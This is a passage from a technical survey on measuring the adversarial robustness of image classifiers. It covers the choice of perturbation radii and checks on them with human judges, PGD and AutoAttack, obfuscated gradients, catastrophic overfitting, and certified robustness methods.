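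Afzal and colleagues also tried replacing the human judge with a panel of classifiers, 9 for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of the panel agreed on. The panel identified only 35 of the 79 defensible answers on MNIST and 8 of the 35 on CIFAR-10. It may be useful for sorting images before people look at them, but it misses too many defensible answers to replace human judges.

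### ImageNet and the choice of guide

Whether an attack changes the class people see in an image depends heavily on which network it targets. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered ImageNet photographs under an l2 limit and showed them for a fifth of a second each to a total of 119 people recruited online. The participants chose among nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. The researchers ran the attack against a standard network and three adversarially trained versions of the same architecture.

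Attacks on the standard network barely affected people's answers, even at an l2 size of 30. Attacks on a network trained at an l2 radius of 3.0 were much more effective, and at size 30 about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Random perturbations of the same size did not affect people's answers. For comparison, two ordinary ImageNet pictures are typically 130 apart in l2 distance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

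A size of 30 is ten times the customary l2 radius for ImageNet. Even with the most effective guide, the size had to reach about 9 before more than a tenth of answers went to the intended class, and a perturbation within an l-infinity radius of 4/255 has an l2 size of at most 6.09. These results therefore give no reason to think that perturbations within the customary ImageNet radii change labels as broad as "dog" or "bird". However, the benchmark has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, and nobody in this study had to tell breeds apart. A much smaller change might turn one breed of dog into another.

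The study also explains why the radii long seemed safe. An ordinary network reacts to patterns too faint for people to see, so an attack on it adds what looks like noise, and people still see the original object. A robust network ignores most of those patterns, so the attack has to change something people can see too. Checks that use images that fool ordinary networks therefore miss the images whose true label is most likely to have changed. As classifiers get more robust, such images may account for more of their remaining errors.

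### Noticing a change and misreading the picture

Several recent studies asked people whether a picture had been altered, which is a different question from what it shows.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed each of 330 people 50 bird pictures, with ten birds each appearing in the original and with perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People nearly always missed the smallest perturbation, so they were not simply answering "perturbed" every time. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, a 2025 paper on protecting photographs of faces, used an easier set-up.

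In one study, 26 volunteers saw an original face and an altered copy side by side and either picked the altered one or said the two were the same. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* mixed 25 altered pictures with 25 clean ones and asked people to sort them into the two groups.

| Study | Pictures | Spotted at 4/255 | Spotted at 8/255 | Spotted at 16/255 |
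|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | birds, five versions of each | more than half | over 80% | – |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack* | faces, in pairs | chance level | 60.8% | – |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* | 50 mixed pictures | – | 27.4% | 42% |

At the same radius of 8/255, the rate ranges from about a quarter to over four fifths, though the tasks and attacks differ. Redgrave and Czajka also showed every participant an example at 8/255 before the test, and people who see five versions of the same bird can compare them. *RAID* does not call its own images "imperceptible" and instead reports measured distortion. Mean LPIPS more than doubles between 8/255 and 16/255, to 0.24, and reaches 0.40 at 32/255.

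Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks. That matters if an attacker has to get past a human operator, but visible noise on a picture of a bird doesn't change its true label. Conversely, someone who sees only an altered picture of a horse may find nothing suspicious and call it a dog. Checking a benchmark's radius therefore requires asking people what the altered image shows, not whether they notice the change.

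### Classifiers that hold their answer too long

An invalid image counts against a classifier that follows the change. A classifier that keeps its original answer gets credit for an error. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied such errors inside the ball, and the same five researchers extended the work a year later, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Write $O(x)$ for the class that people would assign. An invariance-based adversarial example $x^*$ for a correctly classified image $x$ satisfies

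$$F(x^*) = F(x), \qquad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

and people must still see some class in it, so plain noise doesn't qualify.

To make such images from MNIST digits, the researchers took a test digit and searched the training set for a digit of another class that came close to it after a small rotation, shift, shear or change of size. For l0, they kept only the pixels that differed strongly, grouped them into clusters, and tried subsets of the clusters until a small change turned, for example, an 8 into a 3. For l-infinity, they moved every pixel towards the other digit as far as the radius allowed. One of them also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones.

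| Images | People read a different digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| l0, automatic, about 26 pixels changed | 55% |
| l-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 2019 text gives lower counts, 48 for l0 and 14 for l-infinity at 0.3, and includes an image only if 70% of viewers agreed on the new digit. The 55% and 21% figures probably include any image for which the new digit was the most common answer. Even the lower counts are a problem for the customary radius of 0.3.

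An earlier human check had seemed to show that changes of this size were harmless. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) changed 4.02% of the values in MNIST digits on average, or about 32 pixels, and reported that people still read the digits correctly while a network did not. Tramèr and colleagues changed fewer pixels and altered what people read in about half the cases. The 2015 perturbations were meant to fool a network, so the human check was little evidence that every image in the ball keeps its true label.

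A proof of robustness doesn't show that the radius preserves the true label, because it proves only that the network will keep giving the same answer, even if the digit has changed. Zhang and colleagues had trained an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that radius, the network gave the original label 96 times, as the certificate would suggest, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63 (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time.

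Tramèr and colleagues also argue that robust training makes this failure worse. On the images altered by 0.3 that changed class for people, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never agreed with them. That comparison rests on about 21 images, and the 2019 version of the table lists 0% for the undefended network too. Stronger evidence comes from networks trained at radii from 0 to 0.4, whose agreement with people fell as the training radius rose. On images altered by 0.3 or more, even a network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

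A network this rigid can still score well on MNIST because the digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. Among such digits, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains useful under perturbations of 0.4, even though it isn't what makes a digit an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues trained on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the robust networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

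Changing the radius cannot remove both kinds of error. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class people see in $x$. Because lp distance doesn't follow human judgement, some harmless changes are larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, a perturbation of l2 size 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while a random perturbation of the same size was invisible. With a radius below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a classifier can count as robust and still fail on these harmless changes, while with a radius above it, a classifier must mislabel an image whose class has changed to count as robust. A distance that avoided this for every image would have to place all images of the same class closer together than any two of different classes. Such a distance would allow perfect classification by looking up the nearest labelled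 example, so finding it is as hard as classifying the images.

The value of $\varepsilon^*(x)$ also varies from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others, and doubted that one radius could suit a whole dataset. Few studies so far have looked at images beyond the customary radii. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that leave a model's answer unchanged, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps with these large ones.

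### A procedure for checking a radius

The following check takes a few days for a new dataset, mostly in collecting answers from people.

1. **Measure the class separation.** Find the closest pairs of images with different labels under the chosen norm and look at them. Remove duplicates with conflicting labels and pictures that nobody can read. If a sound pair remains closer than twice the radius, the radius is too large. If none does, carry on, because a pass here says nothing about new images in the ball.

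2. **Make the images most likely to be invalid.** Attack the most robust networks available, at the full radius, and more than one of them. Run some attacks towards specific classes that people might confuse. For simple images such as digits, also blend each image towards its nearest neighbour in another class, and let someone try by hand. Include test images on which the networks withstand the attack, since the ones they get "right" may also be invalid.

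3. **Measure every perturbation again.** Compare the saved image with the untouched original. Fort found that an attack meant for 8/255 had used the result of each round as the starting point for the next, so the perturbation grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty. Images like that would make a sound radius look invalid.

4. **Ask people what the image shows.** Use people who didn't make the images, mix in unaltered originals, and never show the two versions of a picture to the same person. Offer "unclear" and "more than one class" as answers. Several people should see each image. Don't ask whether it looks altered.

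5. **Fix the rule for "invalid" in advance**, for example that fewer than half the viewers name the original class. Apply it to the originals too. The difference between the two rates is the part that the perturbation caused, and an original that fails the rule should leave the test set whatever the radius.

6. **Work out what the sample can show.** If $n$ randomly chosen test images yield no invalid image at all, the true share $p$ could still be as high as the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, at 95% confidence. That is about $3/n$, so 300 images without a failure only rule out shares above 1%. The result covers the attacks in step 2, and a better attack could find more.

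7. **Repeat at two or three smaller radii, then decide.** If a smaller radius brings the invalid share close to zero and still separates good classifiers from bad ones, use it. If comparison with published scores requires the customary radius, keep it and report the invalid share beside the score. A lead of two points means little when 5% of the test images have invalid versions in their balls. Anyone who removes invalid images should remove the same ones for every classifier and publish the list.

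## Running the attack and trusting the number

Once the radius is set, an evaluator has to search the ball around every test image for an error. A weak search finds few errors and makes the classifier look more robust than it is, so the evaluator needs both a strong attack and some evidence that it worked.

### One step of PGD

PGD alternates between a step that raises the loss and a projection back into the ball. With $x$ for the original image, $x^t$ for the image after $t$ steps, $g$ for the gradient of the loss at $x^t$ and $\alpha$ for the step size, the updates for l-infinity and l2 are

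$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\infty\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big), \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_2\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big)$$

In l-infinity the projection $\Pi$ limits each value $v_j$ separately:

$$\Pi_\infty(v)_j = \min\{\max\{v_j,\; x_j - \varepsilon,\; 0\},\; x_j + \varepsilon,\; 1\}$$

In l2, the usual code scales the perturbation down to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer, then clips each pixel value of the perturbed image to the valid range. Clipping can't push the image out of the $\varepsilon$-ball, because the original image is itself in the valid range.

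This example uses an image of three values, a radius of 8/255 and a step size of 3/255. Everything in the table except the gradient is in units of 1/255.

| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 128 | 252 | 50 |
| Image after some earlier steps | 134 | 254 | 46 |
| Gradient | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.01 |
| l-infinity: after the step | 137 | 257 | 43 |
| l-infinity: after the projection | 136 | 255 | 43 |
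| l2: after the step | 135.8 | 256.4 | 45.97 |
| l2: after the projection | 134.4 | 255 | 46.7 |

The l-infinity step moves all three values by 3, although the third gradient is 80 times smaller than the second. The projection then moves the first value back to the edge of the ball (128 + 8) and the second back to the maximum pixel value. The l2 step barely changes the third value. It lengthens the perturbation from 7.5 to 9.8, so the projection multiplies every change from the original values by 0.81, and the third value ends up closer to its original than it was before the step.

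The evaluator still has to choose the number of steps, the step size and the starting point. Mądry and colleagues found that the final loss hardly depended on the starting point. The loss also levelled off after a few steps, and the end points of different runs lay about as far apart as random points in the perturbation ball. On networks like theirs, then, an image has many different adversarial examples of similar strength.

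On other networks the settings matter more. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness. The best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% when it maximised the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. Choosing the step size automatically lowered this to 54.00%. Changing the loss as well lowered it to 48.53%, so the loss mattered much more than the step size.

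### AutoAttack's four stages

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order with fixed settings, so nobody has to tune it and nobody can tune it badly.

The first stage is Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps. APGD starts with a step size of twice the radius, large enough to cross the whole ball, and reduces it over the run to shift from exploring the ball to refining the best image found. It blends each move with a quarter of the previous one. It checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

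The weakness of this stage is the loss. Let $z_i$ be the classifier's score for class $i$, and $P_i$ the probability it assigns to that class. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}, \qquad \nabla L = (P_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} P_i \nabla z_i$$

When $P_y$, the probability of the correct class, is close to 1, every other $P_i$ is close to 0 and the gradient nearly vanishes. If the scores are 4, 2 and 1, with the correct class first, $P_y$ is 0.84 and the gradient is informative. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the predicted class for any image, but it makes the wrong classes' probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic stores them as zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

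The next stage therefore runs APGD on another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR; "logits" are the scores). With $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ for the scores in descending order,

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For the scores 4, 2 and 1, the loss is −2/3. It is also −2/3 for 400, 200 and 100, because the factor of 100 cancels. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss either. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right, and is positive only when it is wrong.

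AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which takes nine wrong classes one at a time and tries to raise each one's score $t$ above the correct one:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

The denominator has to change because, with the old one, the fraction would always equal 1 when the target is in third place, and a constant has no gradient. The nine targets are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, and the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image on larger datasets. Croce and Hein found the targeted version stronger than the plain one on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 points. The targeted version uses the fourth-highest score, so it can't run on a task with fewer than four classes.

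FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, rather than the highest loss inside a ball. For each of nine target classes, it approximates the boundary between that class and the correct one by a flat surface and moves towards it. The image counts as broken if the perturbation fits within the radius. FAB uses the gradients of the scores, so it still works when the loss vanishes.

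Square Attack comes last and uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image, keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error, and stops if it hasn't caused one after 5,000 tries. It needs only the output scores, which a classifier has to provide even if it hides its gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, because one adversarial example is enough to count an image as a failure. The final score is the share of images that survive all four attacks. Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on every image. The table shows the accuracy under each attack for five CIFAR-10 networks, by Carmon, Atzmon, Pang, Chan and Xiao and their colleagues, at a perturbation radius of 8/255 or 0.031.

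| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
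| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Carmon's network was adversarially trained in the ordinary way, and all three gradient attacks give nearly the same result on it. Pang's network has no robust accuracy, but the cross-entropy stage alone would have put it at almost 90%. Dividing the scores of Atzmon's network by a constant made plain PGD far more effective against it. Square Attack does best on Xiao's network, and FAB achieves nothing there. Across all 49 networks in the comparison, the targeted DLR stage was never more than 12 points short of the best attack, while the cross-entropy stage fell short by as much as 89 points and FAB by as much as 59. On MNIST, Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four.

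### How far the published numbers moved

AutoAttack's result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because its gradient stages can stop at a local optimum and its random stage has a limited number of tries.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of the 49 networks. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. One MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to 0.00%. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a figure obtained with a PGD attack using 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation.

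Scores that start from AutoAttack have fallen much less. When Croce and colleagues described the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021, extra attacks by the developers of the top three entries had lowered those entries' scores by only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 points. All three entries used forms of adversarial training. The later MeanSparse entries, which add a step that flattens gradients, lost between 2 and 3.5 points.

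### Where false robustness comes from

Most large errors come from obfuscated gradients, which don't lead the attacker to the adversarial examples that exist. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, divides the defences that cause this into those that shatter the gradient, those that make it random, and those that make it vanish or explode over many rounds of computation. These types closely match the models that RobustBench turns away. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

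Randomised defences need a different attack. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and judged each of Square Attack's changes by its average effect over 20 runs. They dropped FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that the next random draw can undo the misclassification. All nine of their evaluations of randomised defences gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure. Seven were lower by more than 10 percentage points, including one that fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

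An attack with too few steps can also miss errors. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) includes a CIFAR-10 network, tested at 16/255, that keeps 71.19% accuracy against one step, 13.13% against ten, 8.09% against 20 and 3.12% against 50. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 0.00%, so stopping at ten steps would have overstated its robustness by about 13 points.

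Adding steps doesn't help if the loss is the problem. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained one small CIFAR-10 architecture with more than twenty methods under identical conditions. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one method, LIET, to 49.99%, even though PGD seemed to have converged, with accuracy of 56.69% after ten steps and 55.97% after 50. Using AutoAttack also changes the ranking of the methods. LIET beats multi-step adversarial training with averaged weights under 50-step PGD, 55.97% to 54.17%, but loses to it under AutoAttack, 49.99% to 50.49%.

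An average over training runs can hide one run that is much less robust. For ELLE, another of the methods, Pan and Yao report 47.19% accuracy under 50-step PGD with a standard deviation of 8.82 over three runs, and 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27. If two of the runs scored alike, the third would have scored about 37% under PGD and about 3% under AutoAttack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

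Computing a ten-step attack for every training batch is slow, so many groups train on one-step attacks instead. In Pan and Yao's tests, this cut training time from 6,954 seconds to about 2,000. But a network trained this way can undergo catastrophic overfitting, in which it suddenly loses all its robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy against the one-step attack it trains on holds or even improves. *SORA* (2026) describes PGD accuracy falling to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training set) as one-step accuracy rises rapidly.

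The loss of robustness is easy to miss because the usual training figures still look good. One network in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism* ends training with 80.80% clean accuracy and 76.62% accuracy against a one-step attack at 16/255, but 0.00% against a ten-step attack.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks at several radii and tested each at its own training radius, with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. FreeAT saves time by using each batch several times and recycling the gradients. R-FGSM takes one step from a random starting point, and N-FGSM takes one from a noisier start. R-AAER is Lin's own remedy, added to R-FGSM.

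| Training method, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeAT | 43.74% | 33.14% | 0.00% |
| R-FGSM | 46.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 47.91% | 36.23% | 27.14% |
| R-AAER | 46.14% | 32.17% | 23.87% |

Each figure in the FreeAT row comes from a separately trained network, so the row does not show one network weakening as the attacker gets stronger. The network trained at 16/255 collapsed during training. Training at a smaller radius can also be unreliable. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, R-FGSM averaged 10.58% over three runs with a standard deviation of 13.10, so the outcome depended heavily on the random seed.

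Lin traced the collapse to training images on which the one-step attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few such images exist before the collapse, and training on them bends the network's decision boundary further, which produces more. In one run, their number grew 19-fold in the epoch when the collapse began and reached 66 times its earlier level an epoch later. Robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 weight updates. R-AAER penalises these images during training.

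One-step adversarial training can also be more stable when it starts from a pretrained model. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), one-step training from scratch on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, left almost no PGD robustness at a radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Light fine-tuning of a pretrained transformer with the same one-step attack stayed stable up to a radius of 12, but one of two fine-tuning methods collapsed at 16.

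A developer can measure ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out training images and keep the best checkpoint instead of the last one, as Pan and Yao did. An evaluator who receives only the final network should never accept a one-step score for it.

### Checks on the result

Carlini and colleagues list simple tests that any evaluation should pass. The table combines them with the evidence above.

| Check | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
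|---|---|---|
| Increase the radius in stages | Robust accuracy falls | The attack can't reach the edge of the ball, or its gradients mislead it |
| Go to a huge radius | Accuracy reaches chance or below, normally 0% | The attack is broken, since at 0.5 in l-infinity one grey image lies in every ball |
| Compare one step with many | Many steps break more images | The gradients mislead the longer search |
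| Double the steps, add restarts | Accuracy changes by a fraction of a point | The search was too short or its step size wrong |
| Divide all scores by 10 or 100 | Accuracy under PGD stays the same | The loss was vanishing |
| Run an attack without gradients | It breaks no more images than the gradient attacks | The gradients are hidden |
| Read AutoAttack's warnings | There are none | The model needs an attack of its own |

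A very large accuracy gap between one-step and many-step attacks passes the comparison, but it is a sign of catastrophic overfitting, which is a fault in the classifier. The radius test can fail simply because the steps are too small. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20/255, so at a radius of 32/255 an attack that starts from the original image never gets near the edge, and the accuracy curve goes flat. The step size has to grow with the radius.

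Besides the Square Attack warning described earlier, AutoAttack warns if the model breaks one of RobustBench's entry rules, for example by giving random outputs. These warnings are a reason to distrust the score, and the evaluator should report them with it.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* shows what a healthy result looks like. The accuracy of its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks under seven-step PGD falls steadily to zero as the radius grows. The loss under a one-step attack rises linearly with the radius, which suggests that the gradient at the original image predicts the loss nearby well.

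Passing every check is weaker evidence than failing one. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat five common signs of obfuscated gradients as a complete test and to count any defence without them as sound. The signs don't cover every case, and the group points in particular to defences that inject random noise into the network.

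### When the attack has to fit the model

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works to attack all of it at once. AutoAttack is usually close enough for plain adversarial training, as the tiny corrections to the 2021 leaderboard suggest. A defence needs an adaptive attack if it fails one of the checks, sets off a warning, or adds something to the network that changes the gradient, by design or as a side effect. Examples of such additions are rounding, purification, random noise, and a rule for rejecting suspicious images.

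The adaptive attacks that developers run on their own defences are often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each published with an adaptive evaluation, and got round every one. Some of their methods worked on several defences, but none would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence.

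Each evaluation therefore depends on the skill and patience of whoever runs it, and the developers of a defence have little incentive to break it. Comparing attacks image by image helps, because two attacks that each leave 50% accuracy may have fooled the classifier on different images, and together they might leave only 35%.

AI models may eventually take over some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences without help. The strongest agent broke 75% of the exercise-style defences but only 13% of those taken from real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real ones. The companion site, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists systems such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are several generations old, so the percentages are a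 poor guide to what current models could do. For anyone who plans to hand an evaluation to an agent, the more useful finding is that the agents did much worse on real research code than on exercises.

### How close AutoAttack comes to the best attack known

A network that scores 60% under AutoAttack could have a true robust accuracy of 60% or 50%, and the score doesn't show which. Scionis and colleagues estimated the gap between the AutoAttack score and the true figure by running a large pool of attacks on 30 networks, with 1,000 images per network and norm. Their method builds on AttackBench, an earlier benchmark that ranks attacks instead of defences.

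Each attack in the pool looks for the smallest perturbation that breaks an image. Taking the smallest that any of them found, image by image, gives the robust accuracy under the whole pool at every radius, which Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier. The optimality of a single attack $a$ is then

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_*}$$

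where $\rho(0)$ is clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the radius at which the frontier reaches zero, and $A_a$ and $A_*$ are the areas under the robustness curves of the attack and of the frontier, up to that radius. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9, the frontier reaches zero at 0.1 and has an area of 0.030, and the attack's curve has an area of 0.033. The index is (0.090 − 0.033) / (0.090 − 0.030), or 95%. An attack that matched the frontier everywhere would get 100%.

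AutoAttack tests one radius at a time and returns no distances, so the researchers ran it at ten radii per network and joined the results with straight lines. They also built fixed combinations of attacks from the pool, tuned them on 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. The last column compares the combination that uses 12,000 queries per image with AutoAttack at the usual radii on those 13 networks.

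| Norm | AutoAttack's optimality, all 30 networks | Mean robust accuracy under the new combination |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 98.3% to 99.9% | 0.2 points above AutoAttack's |
| l2 | 93.7% to 99.99% | 1.5 points below AutoAttack's |
| l1 | 93.6% to 99.3% | 0.6 points below AutoAttack's |

AutoAttack's l-infinity figures are about as good as anyone can currently get. The new combination never lowered them by more than 0.5 points, or five images out of 1,000. The l2 gaps come mostly from networks trained in l-infinity. One such ImageNet network had 20.3% robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 3.0 under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained in l2, the two differed by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack's l2 scores are therefore most reliable on RobustBench's l2 track, and less reliable for testing whether l-infinity robustness carries over to l2.

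AutoAttack uses fewer queries on weak networks, because they lose most of their images in the first stage. Scionis and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. At the usual radii, AutoAttack used between 183 queries per image, for a network with no l-infinity robustness, and 7,566, for one that kept 77.1% accuracy in l2. The higher figure implies nearly 10,000 queries for each surviving image and about 76 million for the full CIFAR-10 test set. An evaluator can't shorten AutoAttack for a rough answer or extend it for a better one, whereas the new combinations can be run with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries.

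An optimality near 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better. Every attack in the pool uses gradients, and the researchers warn that it doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients. On Xiao's network, where Square Attack beat all the gradient attacks, a pool like this could have put the frontier far too high and still given its best attack an optimality near 100%.

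## Certifying a radius instead of attacking it

More searching can never prove that an image is safe, so a certifier computes a result that holds for the whole ball. Researchers do this in three main ways: they bound a network's output over the ball, build networks whose output can only change slowly as the input changes, or take a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Each method has its own customary radii, and most of these radii are much smaller than the ones used with attacks.

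### Bounding the output over the ball

A margin is the correct class's score minus the score of another class. An image is safe if all its margins (nine on CIFAR-10) stay above zero throughout the ball.

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation. It starts from the range that each pixel value can take and works out, layer by layer, the range of every value inside the network. Suppose one internal value $u$ can be anywhere from −1 to 1 for images in the ball, and the margin is

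$$m = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$$

Each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, so the interval method gives $m \ge 1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$, which doesn't prove that the image is safe. The image is actually safe, because one of the two outputs is always zero and the smallest possible margin is therefore 0.5. The interval method's bound is too low because it treats the two outputs as unrelated.

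Linear bounds preserve the relation. For $u$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ never exceeds $(1+u)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$ never exceeds $(1-u)/2$. Adding the two bounds cancels $u$, which gives $m \ge 0.5$ and completes the proof. Splitting the problem by the sign of $u$ also works. If $u$ is positive, the second ReLU is zero, and if $u$ is negative, the first one is, so $m \ge 0.5$ in both cases. Repeating such splits until every case is settled is called branch and bound. On a ReLU network it makes the verifier complete, meaning that, given enough time, it ends in a proof or an adversarial example.

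Time is the difficulty, since every split can double the number of cases and a larger radius leaves more units to split.

The strongest current tool, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, tunes their slopes by gradient ascent, and then splits the problem into smaller cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists its results on six networks trained to be easy to verify, with up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The last column counts both certified and undecided images, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

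| Dataset and l-infinity radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
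| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The undecided images alone took almost 35 days of computing. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is nearly six points lower than the other network's, but the wide network may still be more robust, because the ranges for their robust accuracy overlap. A ranking by certified accuracy therefore partly reflects how easy the networks are to verify.

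### Networks whose scores change slowly

A network with scores $F(x)$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the image by some l2 distance never moves the list of scores by more than $L$ times that distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting rule. If $F_{(1)}$ and $F_{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest scores, the answer cannot change within an l2 radius of

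$$r(x) = \frac{F_{(1)}(x) - F_{(2)}(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the gap closes fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the list of scores moves by a distance $s$, each of these two scores can change by $s/\sqrt{2}$, which shrinks the gap by $\sqrt{2}\,s$.

With $L = 1$ and top scores of 0.62 and 0.35, the radius is 0.27/1.414 = 0.191, or 48.7/255. The image is therefore certified at the customary radius of 36/255 (0.141) but not at 72/255 (0.282). Certification requires a gap between the scores of 0.20 at 36/255 and 0.40 at 72/255. The calculation takes one run of the network and gives a radius, whereas a verifier only gives a yes or no for a radius fixed beforehand.

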